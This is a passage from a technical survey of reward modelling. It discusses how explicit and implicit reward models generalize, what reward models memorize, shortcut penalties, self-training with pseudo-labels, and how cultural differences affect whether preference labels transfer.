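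The score may be this low partly because of the choice of words. Two of the four rejected training responses began with "My", and so did both of the reworded responses that should have won. That fits the claim that implicit models rely on individual tokens, but a different rewording might have given a higher score.

#### Where the ordering reverses

In the larger experiments, the researchers updated all the weights of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models either on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4, or on 1,000 from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

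| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New prompts from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same, with responses reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same, with responses in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | The same, with responses in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
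| Chat | Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | New problems from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Code (RewardBench) | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| Mathematics | Chat (UltraFeedback) | 48.7% | 47.5% |

The first row matters most for reusing labels on similar prompts, because the researchers reworded or translated only the responses, not the prompts. The explicit model did better in that row in all 18 comparisons (six language models, each trained three times). It still did better when the responses were reworded, although its accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

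The implicit models overtook the explicit ones when the subject changed. After training on chat, the implicit models scored 22 points higher on RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the explicit models were close to chance. The implicit models were also better at code after either kind of training. The theory explains why explicit models should lose their advantage on subjects far from the training data, but not why implicit models should overtake them, and the researchers leave that question open.

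The mathematics rows show that testing models only on the dataset they were trained on can hide large differences between them. Both types scored 97% on new problems from their own dataset, but on another mathematics set the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The implicit models had scored 73.7% on that set after training on chat, so training on mathematics labels instead seems to have made them worse, presumably because they learned patterns of wording specific to RewardMATH.

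One competing explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The implicit model generated no correct routes but still recognized correct ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

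### What reward models memorize

Even an explicit reward model can fit a label without learning anything that applies to other prompts. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model on 25 different random subsets of a dataset. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. Its counterfactual memorization score is

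average probability of the human choice when the comparison was in training − the same average when it was not

If the model gives the human's choice a 95% chance after training on the comparison but only 35% otherwise, the score is 0.60. The model would predict the wrong answer from the other labels, and it gets this one right only by memorizing it. The second average, here 35%, matters most for reusing labels because it measures how well other labels predict this one. Verhoeven and colleagues kept each user's comparisons together when splitting the data, so the model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from that person's other labels.

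They used two human preference datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 comparisons) and Community (about 137,000). They then looked for features of the replies, users and datasets that predicted the scores, and drew three conclusions.

First, the reward models memorized easy comparisons. When users strongly preferred one reply, the models fitted the label much better if they had trained on it, but held-out strong preferences were not much easier to predict than weaker ones. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful because memorization would be more useful for close or unusual cases. The result is less surprising for PRISM, where the training objective used the strength of each preference, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the objective did not use it.

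Second, the reward models memorized incidental patterns from how the datasets were built. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the replies, and the predictions depended strongly on which one wrote each reply. The reward models had learned to favour the style of popular chatbots, and they memorized cases where a less popular chatbot won. This is the same "N beats M" preference as in routing, but a reward model is supposed to judge the replies themselves. In Community, the memorized labels came disproportionately from users with less formal education, almost all of whom joined in a second round of recruitment.

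Third, the models applied simple rules too widely. On unseen comparisons, they tended to favour replies that were longer and more complex, or that complied with the request. They had to memorize the cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal. Lu and colleagues found that the network carried refusals over to prompts where refusing was wrong, and Verhoeven and colleagues found the same for compliance.

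These findings come mainly from a reward model with 1 billion parameters, although a smaller run with a larger model gave strongly correlated scores. Each held-out average comes from only five training runs, and the features are associated with memorization but may not cause it. The findings still give a reason to doubt that high accuracy on new prompts comes from similarity. A reward model that always chose the longer reply would transfer equally well to any dataset where people usually prefer longer replies, however different its prompts.

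### Preferences that ignore the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, divide a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on the response and the prompt together:

r(x, y) = a(y) + b(x, y)

Unlike the prompt offset c(x), the prompt-free part a(y) differs between responses, so it doesn't cancel in a comparison.

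Mao and colleagues define the two parts using information theory, but averaging gives the general idea. Suppose a reward model scores the softened reply to Daniel 1.4 higher than the blunt one. If it scores the softened reply 1.1 higher on average across many unrelated prompts, then 1.1 of the gap is prompt-free and the other 0.3 comes from the prompt. For "my old friend Daniel", where the true gap was −0.4, the prompt-related part would have to be −1.5 for the model to score the pair correctly.

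A model with no prompt-related part applies every preference at full strength to every prompt, like the Gaussian process that adds its prompt and response kernels. This is correct for a preference against garbled text. But in pairs like those of Pitis and colleagues, the preference between the same two replies reverses with the context. The model gets exactly one of the two cases right, so its accuracy is 50%.

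Ordinary training does little to prevent this. In most datasets, each pair of replies appears with only one prompt, and often one reply looks better whatever the prompt is, so a model can fit the label from the replies alone. Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free rewards to decide which training examples to prioritize, and they report that this improves generalization. Their method needs no additional model to separate the prompt-free part of the reward from the rest.

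### Penalizing shortcuts

Another approach is to change the training loss. GRM, a method from 2024, trains the reward model to keep generating text as well as to score it. This regularizes the hidden states (the network's internal representations) so that learning from a limited set of comparisons doesn't erase what those states already encode about language.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead penalize reliance on particular features of the responses. These include length, variety of vocabulary, and a language model's rating of how much the response flatters the user. Their loss for a comparison between B and A is

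−log σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) − λ₁ K(B, A) ) + λ₂ R

where σ is the logistic function. K is a weighted average of RBF kernels, one for each feature, and is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features. Subtracting it means that such a pair needs a larger score gap to reach the same loss, so training puts more weight on comparisons that length or flattery can't explain. R adds up the squared correlations between the scores and each feature within a batch. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

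Like DPO-Kernels, this method uses a kernel for comparisons within one prompt, so it doesn't link a label to similar prompts. The kernel term is also small. It adds at most 0.1 to the required gap, because Ye and colleagues never raise λ₁ above 0.1 and K is at most 1. The correlation penalty may therefore account for much of the effect.

Ye and colleagues compared the methods on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, using versions of Llama-3 8B.

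| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Hidden-state regularization (GRM) | 98.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| Shortcut penalties | 98.7 | 68.3 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 87.8 |

Hidden-state regularization scores 2.3 points higher than ordinary training, and the shortcut penalties score 3.1 points higher. Other details of training could explain the small difference between the two methods. Most of the improvement is in reasoning. Hard chat, which contains subtler comparisons, improves by only about 3 points.

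On a second test, RM-Bench, the penalties reduced the correlations of the model's scores with length, tone and flattery to nearly zero. But on the test's hardest comparisons, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the model chose correctly only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Evidently, removing the overall correlation with a shortcut doesn't prevent errors where the shortcut is most misleading.

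Improvements on the original dataset are even weaker evidence, because its held-out prompts usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* examines this risk for strong reward models trained on a weaker model's labels and then tested on different preferences. Developers can also train on paraphrases to discourage the model from relying on exact wording, but they need to be confident that each paraphrase leaves the preference unchanged.

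Anyone who wants to penalize shortcuts has to decide which features are shortcuts. Ye and colleagues' list also includes ratings of creativity and helpfulness, which are often good reasons to prefer a reply. Even length is a virtue when the user asks for a detailed explanation, though it is a fault when the user asks for a yes or no. A penalty based only on the responses is the same in both cases.

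## Filling in missing labels with a model's own predictions

A reward model can rank replies to prompts that nobody has judged. In self-training, these rankings are used as pseudo-labels, which are preference labels from a model instead of a person, to train the model further. Pseudo-labels cost so little to produce that a developer can turn 500 human labels into 50,000 training pairs. But when pseudo-labels are wrong, training on them can make the model more confident in its mistakes.

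### Train, predict, filter and retrain

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, used this procedure:

1. Train a model on the labelled pairs to predict which of two replies people prefer.
2. Use the model to predict the preference in each unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the predictions that have at least 80% confidence, and record each one as a definite label.
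4. Train the model again on the original labels and the kept pseudo-labels, then return to step 2.

Without the filter in step 3, the final model would perform exactly as the first one did, according to He and colleagues.

They tested the procedure on about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, hiding most of the labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | Trained on all the labels |
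|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Self-training gave the larger model almost nine-tenths of the gain that the hidden labels would have given. Some of this may come from extra training, because every round reuses the original labels. The unlabelled pairs also came from the same eight datasets as the labelled ones, so many presumably had prompts similar to labelled ones. The experiment is good evidence that self-training can fill gaps within a dataset, but it only weakly supports using self-training to extend preferences to a new kind of prompt.

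### One score threshold for every prompt

Many datasets contain prompts with only one response. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) use such data by labelling a response a winner if its score is above a threshold and a loser if it is below. To choose the threshold, they estimate how the scores of winning and losing responses are distributed in the labelled pairs, then pick the value with the lowest estimated error rate.

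Mistral 7B, trained on 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single responses, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.2% for the best other method with the same labels. Llama 3 8B reached only about 15%, no better than the method of He and colleagues.

Some of these gains may not come from correctly transferred preferences. In a toy test, Lee and colleagues reversed half of the labels in a set of ten pairs, and their method still reached 75.7% accuracy. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about the preference, so something else must have helped. In another example, the trained model explained how to sew on a button in the same step-by-step format as a similar answer in the unlabelled data, so it may simply have learned to imitate good answers.

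Lee and colleagues justify the threshold with a theorem. If the average scores of the winning and losing labelled responses are far enough apart, some threshold very probably separates all the winners from all the losers. For 611 pairs, a 95% guarantee and equal, normally distributed spread in both groups, the theorem requires averages about nine standard deviations apart. In their plots, however, the two groups overlap substantially early in training. The practical rule can still be used when the groups overlap, but some pseudo-labels will then be wrong.

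A single threshold also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which the prompt offset can prevent. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model scores two replies to one prompt 101 and 100, and two other replies to another prompt 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 marks both replies to the first prompt as winners and both replies to the second as losers, so half of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

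The method learns a separate preference for each user. During training, it penalizes the square of each labelled pair's average score, which pushes that average towards zero. If the averages reached zero, the two responses in each example pair would score 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero would separate winners from losers. The method then fits a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that the user would prefer the response. It pseudo-labels a response as a winner for that user if the probability is clearly high and as a loser if it is clearly low, and leaves other responses unlabelled. Because the probabilities are specific to each user, the same response can be a winner for one user and a loser for another.

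Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on Reddit summaries that real people had compared, and on simulated users built from human ratings. For users in the training data, adding pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. The penalty made almost no difference on its own, so its benefit comes from making the pseudo-labels usable.

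The benefit also depended on which models wrote the unlabelled responses. In a test with simulated users and some deliberately wrong labels, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the responses came from the same language models as the labelled data. When the responses all came from two other models, the gain fell to 0.7 points.

Centring the scores also discards information about how good the replies to a prompt are overall. After centring, two excellent replies have the same average score as two terrible ones, so a "winner" is better than the other replies to its prompt but may still be bad.

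### Labelling with a probe on a model's activations

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use a much smaller model, a linear probe, to supply the labels. They run each prompt and reply through a language model and record the activations, the numbers the network computes internally, from three middle layers. They fit the probe on 500 labelled pairs to estimate whether people preferred a reply, using a weighted sum of these numbers. They then use the probe to score both replies in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and label the higher-scoring one as preferred.

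The probe's accuracy was 58% to 62% on HH-RLHF (a set of human comparisons), 60% to 63% on UltraFeedback, and 75% to 80% on Nectar (another chat dataset). Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that the probe is close to the limit on HH-RLHF because annotators agree only about 63% of the time, but the limit is higher than the agreement rate. If the majority is equally large for every pair, 63% agreement means that about 76% of labels match the majority, so a model that always predicted the majority preference would score about 76%.

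Results from asking a language model directly which reply was better varied widely between datasets. None of the five models tested scored above about 51% on HH-RLHF, but the largest reached 90% on Nectar, well above the probe's score.

Galatolo and Beloucif then trained language models on the probe's labels with four methods: Direct Preference Optimization (DPO); IPO, which changes DPO's loss to reduce overfitting; CPO, which drops the reference model; and KTO, which learns from individual responses marked good or bad. The table shows how often models trained on probe labels won and lost against models trained on other labels for HH-RLHF. An AI judge picked the winners, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The figures are averages over five language models.

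| Training method | Against 50,000 original labels | Against 50,000 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26% won, 64% lost | 37% won, 34% lost |
| IPO | 45% won, 22% lost | 45% won, 37% lost |
| CPO | 27% won, 49% lost | 37% won, 30% lost |
| KTO | 33% won, 47% lost | 62% won, 15% lost |

DPO was the least robust to the errors. In all ten of Galatolo and Beloucif's IPO runs on Nectar and UltraFeedback, probe labels gave worse results than random ones, which casts doubt on their view that IPO is the most robust. Labels that are at least 75% correct, as on Nectar, should be better than random ones, so the IPO runs may reflect a training problem rather than tolerance for errors. KTO did better with probe labels than with random ones in all 15 runs across the three datasets, which is stronger evidence that the probe's labels are useful.

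Label smoothing, which trains a model as if each label had some chance of being wrong, made DPO more robust. For the smallest model, setting that chance to 40% cut its losses against the original labels from 63% to 33%, mostly by turning them into ties. This setting makes sense for a probe that is right about 60% of the time.

The probe reduces the number of labels needed, but by less than the hundredfold the paper claims. With DPO on HH-RLHF, most models trained on the probe's labels did about as well as they would have with 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. The probe needed 500, so the reduction was roughly two- to fivefold.

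### Aligning labelled and unlabelled prompts

DIAL, the method that Wu and Choudhury used for translated questions, learns from unlabelled examples without labelling them. It adds two outputs to a language model: an ordinary reward score, trained on the labelled comparisons, and a critic, trained to distinguish the embeddings of labelled and unlabelled examples.

The language model meanwhile learns to make the two sets of embeddings harder to distinguish by reducing the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. If this works, good Korean replies have embeddings close to those of good English ones and receive similar reward scores.

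On legal questions in Korean, a reward model trained only on English had an accuracy of 0.60, and DIAL raised this to 0.68. A model trained on labelled Korean text reached 0.69. On simple explanations in Chinese, where training on English already worked well, accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.67 with DIAL. These scores measure agreement with the original votes on the English text.

Wu and Choudhury also prove that the error on the unlabelled examples is at most the error on the labelled ones plus a multiple of the distance between the two sets. The proof assumes the same preferences hold in both sets. If preferences reverse between them, reducing the distance makes the model apply the wrong preference more reliably.

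Even with shared preferences, the method can match the wrong examples. Wu and Choudhury describe a task of finding the odd one out. Suppose the labelled examples contain one vegetable among fruits, and the unlabelled ones contain one fruit among vegetables. The network could align the two sets and still learn the rule "not a fruit", which is right for the labelled examples but wrong for the unlabelled ones.

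### How errors reinforce one another

Suppose a model produces 1,000 pseudo-labels, 800 of them correct. The prompts form four clusters of 250, and within each cluster people always prefer the same style of reply, either softened or blunt. For simplicity, assume retraining teaches the model the style that most pseudo-labels in each cluster favor.

| | Errors scattered evenly | All errors in one cluster |
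|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before retraining | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Labels in the worst cluster | 200 right, 50 wrong | 50 right, 200 wrong |
| Wrong predictions after retraining | 0 | 250 |

When the errors are scattered, correct labels outnumber them in every cluster, and retraining removes them all. When the errors are all in one cluster, such as refusals to close friends, the model learns the wrong style there and applies it to the cluster's other 50 prompts, which lowers its accuracy from 80% to 75%. In the next round, all 250 pseudo-labels in the cluster agree, so the model becomes more confident in the mistake. If every label counts equally, restoring a correct majority in the first round would take more than 150 correct human labels in that cluster.

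A confidence threshold can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose the first model gave each of its 1,000 predictions 80% confidence. In both cases, 80% of the predictions are correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. A threshold of 80% keeps every label, including the 200 wrong ones, and a higher threshold discards them all.

In practice, a confidence threshold removes many scattered errors, because these are often close calls on which the model has low confidence. But it can miss clustered errors, because the model can be highly confident in them. For example, if all the human labels on refusals concern acquaintances, and "my old friend" barely changes the embedding, the model will be about as confident about friends as about acquaintances. Other measures of uncertainty can have the same problem.

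He et al. acknowledge that errors can spread through self-training, but think their threshold greatly reduces the problem. They also found that Gemma's confidence matched its accuracy better after three rounds. This is reassuring, but the average could still hide a cluster like the one above. Galatolo and Beloucif found that filtering by confidence barely improved the labels, so they kept every pair.

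### Warning signs

One warning sign is that the kept examples become less varied. The total number kept doesn't show this, so it is better to count them by cluster after each round. If polite refusals make up 10% of the unlabelled prompts but 30% of the kept pseudo-labels, the model is increasingly training on cases that are already easy for it.

Another warning sign is that the model's confidence rises while its accuracy on held-out human labels does not. Accuracy also needs to be checked separately for each type of prompt. He et al. ran three rounds of self-training on PairRM, an existing reward model, without using any labels from the new dataset. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on the hard chat category fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

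The pseudo-labels may not be the cause of such a fall. Gemma 2B scored about 36% on hard chat after self-training, but only 37.5% when trained on all the real labels. He et al. attribute its low score to a conflict between ordinary chat, which rewards long replies, and hard chat, which rewards simple ones. They had no comparable model for PairRM, so the cause of its decline is less clear.

Developers should also look for clusters in which nearly all the pseudo-labels favour the same style. Some preferences are that one-sided, but if human labels on similar prompts are split 70 to 30 and the pseudo-labels are split 99 to 1, someone should compare the pseudo-labels with human labels held back from that cluster. Even ten reliable labels would probably expose the bad cluster in the example, because only about two of them would match its first pseudo-labels. If a cluster has no human labels, it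 is best to leave its pseudo-labels out of training until someone has judged a few of its prompts.

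## When similar prompts need different answers in different cultures

Suppose the annotators who preferred the softened reply to Daniel all live in one society. A user in another society asks, in nearly the same words, for help turning down a dinner, so the two prompts have a similarity of 0.95. Most people in the user's society find a long apology between friends insincere and would choose the blunt reply. With a kernel based only on the text, the formulas for a single numerical label give the softened reply a predicted gap of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, with a variance of 0.278. The model therefore wrongly predicts, with 93% probability, that the softened reply is better. A better text embedding wouldn't help, because the two prompts mean the same thing.

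Labels from the second society don't help much either if the dataset doesn't record who gave them. Say 90% of the labels come from the first society and 10% from the second, and each society is unanimous. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the labels gives the softened reply a 90% chance of being preferred, which is wrong for everybody in the second society.

### Adding a culture term

The kernel needs another input, the society g of the person whose preference it describes:

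k((x, y, g), (x′, y′, g′)) = k_P(x, x′) · k_R(y, y′) · c(g, g′)

The culture term c is the correlation between two societies' preferences when the prompt and the replies are the same. It is 1 between a society and itself. For one label from the other society, the predictions become

predicted gap = 0.8 · c · s

variance = 1 − 0.8 · c² · s²

The table applies these formulas to the second dinner prompt, with s = 0.95.

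| Culture term c | Predicted gap | Variance | Chance softened is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.278 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.820 | 66% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −0.38 | 0.820 | 34% |

If the correlation between two societies' preferences is 0, a label from one doesn't change the prediction for the other. If the correlation is −0.5, a preference for the softer answer in one society is mild evidence that the other prefers the blunter one.

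The correlation c can be strongly negative between two societies, but not between every pair in a large group. If societies A and B want opposite things, and so do B and C, then A and C agree. If every pair among n societies has the same correlation, c can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three societies and about −0.01 for ninety.

A single correlation for each pair of societies is also too coarse. People everywhere presumably dislike garbled text, even where they disagree about apologies. Suppose half of the prior variance comes from such shared preferences and the other half from matters of tact, where c is −0.5. The overall correlation is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Using 0.25 for every preference would discard most of the information about clarity and still push predictions about soft refusals in the wrong direction. Where there are enough labels, each kind of preference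 should have its own culture term.

### Estimating the term from old labels

If the old dataset contains labels from both societies on the same prompts and replies, a rough estimate takes one line:

c ≈ (2 × agreement across societies − 1) / (2 × agreement within a society − 1)

Each rate is the share of cases in which two annotators choose the same reply. Suppose two annotators from the same society agree 78% of the time. If annotators from different societies agree 64% of the time, c is 0.28 / 0.56 = 0.5. If they agree 50% of the time, c is 0, and at 36% it is −0.5. When the two societies judged similar rather than identical prompts, the within-society rate should come from pairs of prompts that are equally similar, so that differences in the text aren't mistaken for differences in culture.

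Estimating c precisely takes a lot of data. With 100 independent cross-society pairs, an estimate of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.34, even if the within-society rate is known exactly.

Maximizing the marginal likelihood uses all the labels together, as it did for the length scale. Suppose two prompts, one from each society, have a similarity of 0.95 and conflicting labels. With the noise variance used before, those labels are about twice as probable if c is −0.5 as if it is 0.5. With ten pairs this similar, eight of which conflict, the ratio rises to about 70.

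Labels from one society can't be used to estimate c, which measures how closely two societies' preferences agree. The value of c between a society and itself is always 1, so the likelihood of those labels doesn't depend on c for any other society. The labels are equally probable whether a second society agrees completely or wants the opposite, and collecting more of them wouldn't change that. Someone with labels from only one society has to assume a value for c or get it from another source, such as a survey.

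### How much everyday norms differ

The largest survey of this kind is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of 10 situations, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The 150 combinations include kissing in a job interview, bargaining in a restaurant and laughing out loud in a library.

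The survey is fairly encouraging for reusing labels. The 150 scenarios ranked in a similar order of acceptability everywhere, and the researchers call the variation between societies relatively small. Part of that variation is also harmless, because some societies were more permissive about almost everything, and a difference in overall level cancels out of comparisons, as the prompt offset does. The level does matter when the user asks whether something is acceptable at all, such as bargaining in a restaurant.

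People in different societies can prefer opposite replies because they object to different behaviour. In the survey, societies that put care, fairness and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive about vulgar behaviour but less permissive about inconsiderate behaviour. Readers from societies that differ in this way might therefore choose differently between a kind reply that contains a swear word and a clean reply that dismisses someone's feelings. Nobody in the survey judged chatbot replies, so this is a guess, but it is another reason to doubt that one culture term fits every topic.

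Norms also change over time. In all 22 societies that an earlier team had surveyed about twenty years before, crying had become more acceptable, by an average of 0.56 points. Flirting had become 0.34 points less acceptable. A label set that is several years old could therefore be wrong for the society that produced it.

### Asking a language model what other societies prefer

A developer with no labels from a society might ask a language model what people there think. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested how well this works in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They gave four models the name of a society and a scenario, asked for the average rating people there would give, and compared the answers with the survey.

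| Model | Correlation with the survey across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, within a scenario | Size of the differences between societies, relative to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models could predict which behaviours people find acceptable, but not which societies object more to a given behaviour. Survey noise explains little of this. A perfect predictor would have reached a correlation of about 0.90 across societies, while correcting for noise on both sides raised the models' correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. All four models also understated the differences between societies. A culture term based on their answers would probably be too close to 1, so labels would be reused in societies where they don't apply.

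The models did better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so the training data may cover those differences better. The four models did well and badly on mostly the same behaviours, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

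When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. So a developer who uses a model's default judgements as pseudo-labels is assuming a particular society, possibly without having chosen it.

The survey is an imperfect standard because it used volunteers, and on average about 70% of each society's sample were students. The sampling probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

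### Disagreement within each country

Everyday norms differ from preferences between chatbot replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured those preferences directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and professional translators put the prompts and replies into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose among four replies to each.

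For most prompts, two replies took opposite sides of a known difference in values, and a third was balanced. These differences included traditional or religious versus secular values, and an emphasis on economic and physical security versus individual self-expression. The fourth reply was the default reply from the language model Llama 3.3. The researchers excluded choices of the default reply from their main analysis and gave each person an average score on each difference.

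In all five countries, the scores centred near the balanced position, and people disagreed to a similar extent. Each country had a substantial share of people in every combination of the two differences, including secular people who put security first and traditional people who valued self-expression. A reward model that assumed one preference per country would be wrong for many people in each.

#### Labels can't show a difference that the replies don't contain

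The same study found that language models can produce too narrow a range of replies, which can make societies look more alike than they are. In English, the 21 models tested almost always wrote secular replies that favoured self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. A typical set of four sampled replies included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

The paper illustrates the consequence with the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four replies are secular, both groups must choose among them for other reasons, such as clarity or warmth. Their labels may then agree closely, and the formula for c would give a value near 1, even though the groups would have disagreed about a religious reply. High agreement across cultures is reassuring only if the replies differed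 in ways those cultures might care about.

Asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. To test whether this makes preferences easier to learn, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o label replies according to one value at a time and trained models on the labels. Models trained on ordinarily sampled replies beat the originals only about half the time, even when the replies came from 21 different models. Those trained on the deliberately varied replies won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also picked the winners, so the experiment is evidence about how the choice of replies affects training, not about how well models learn from real people.

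#### A dataset with several annotators per prompt

The team then used varied replies to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas most preference datasets have one annotator per prompt.

This overlap makes the dataset unusually suitable for estimating a culture term. Pairs of annotators from the same country give the within-society rate, and pairs from different countries give the rate across societies wherever they judged the same prompt and replies. Someone with a different label set could use Community Alignment to get a rough value of c for these five countries, but not for Korea or Nigeria. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, and these explanations can help distinguish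 a cultural objection from a complaint about length.

### Reward models and local customs

Benchmarks for reward models usually state the culture or imply it through the language, which makes the task easier than the dinner example. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called CARB, with 8,576 prompts about ten cultures. The prompts cover general knowledge, values, safety and language (such as idioms). For each prompt, a reward model must pick the best of four replies, so guessing scores 25%.

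The researchers generated the good replies by giving strong language models the right cultural reference material, and the bad ones by giving them material that didn't match. Three people checked 200 sets for each culture, and agreement was above 80%. The benchmark therefore measures whether a reward model can spot a reply that gets a culture wrong, and less directly what people in that culture prefer.

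The best model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scored 76.5%. The best conventional reward model, which gives each reply a single number, scored 73.0%. Models did well on safety and worst on values.

The researchers also altered replies to see what the scores depended on. They changed the custom described in some replies, and in others changed only the wording or language, or removed the culture's name. The best reward models' scores changed most when the custom changed, while weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits. With a weak reward model, a label may therefore transfer because a reply names the right country, even if it describes the wrong custom.

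*Think-as-Locals*, the method proposed in the same paper, trains a language model to write down criteria for judging a reply in the given culture before it chooses. Training rewards the model for choosing correctly and for writing criteria that make the correct choice more probable. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 62.6% to 78.8%. A rival reasoning method improved from 54.6% to 75.5% when the researchers retrained it on the same data. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on cultural comparisons, and a smaller part from the criteria. This is encouraging for people who have such comparisons, but others would still need to obtain them.

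#### Polite replies that break the custom

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at a harder case, in which the prompt names the culture but never mentions the custom. They collected 1,629 cultural norms from existing datasets and had language models turn them into everyday scenarios. After several rounds of automatic checking, they had 4,192 questions on 19 cultures and set aside 222 of them as a test called NormCompass.

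One scenario is a farewell at a German workplace, where a departing employee has just received a gift. According to the norm in the dataset, the employee should open it in front of everyone. One reply recommends this, while the other suggests thanking everybody warmly and opening the gift later in private. The second reply is polite and would be good advice in some other places, and general reward models scored it higher. These real models made the same mistake as in the dinner example. They had learned to reward modesty and warmth, presumably from labels on other prompts, and did so here even though the norm called for the other reply.

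To test for this more generally, Yuan and colleagues made sets of three replies: one that followed the norm, one that was plausible but left out the decisive action, and one that broke the norm. General reward models could do well at preferring the reply that followed the norm to the incomplete one, but they were much less reliable when the alternative was a fluent, polite reply that broke the norm.

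They also trained their own reward models on cultural scenarios and used each one to pick the best of 16 replies. The table gives the average quality of the chosen replies on NormCompass and on CultureForest, a test from a different dataset.

| Method of choosing | Parameters | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| CRISP, small | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.89 |
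| CRISP, larger | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| QRM, a general reward model | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM, a general reward model | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.44 |

On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than picking a reply at random. They also did worse with 16 replies to choose from than with eight; extra replies help only if better replies tend to get higher scores.

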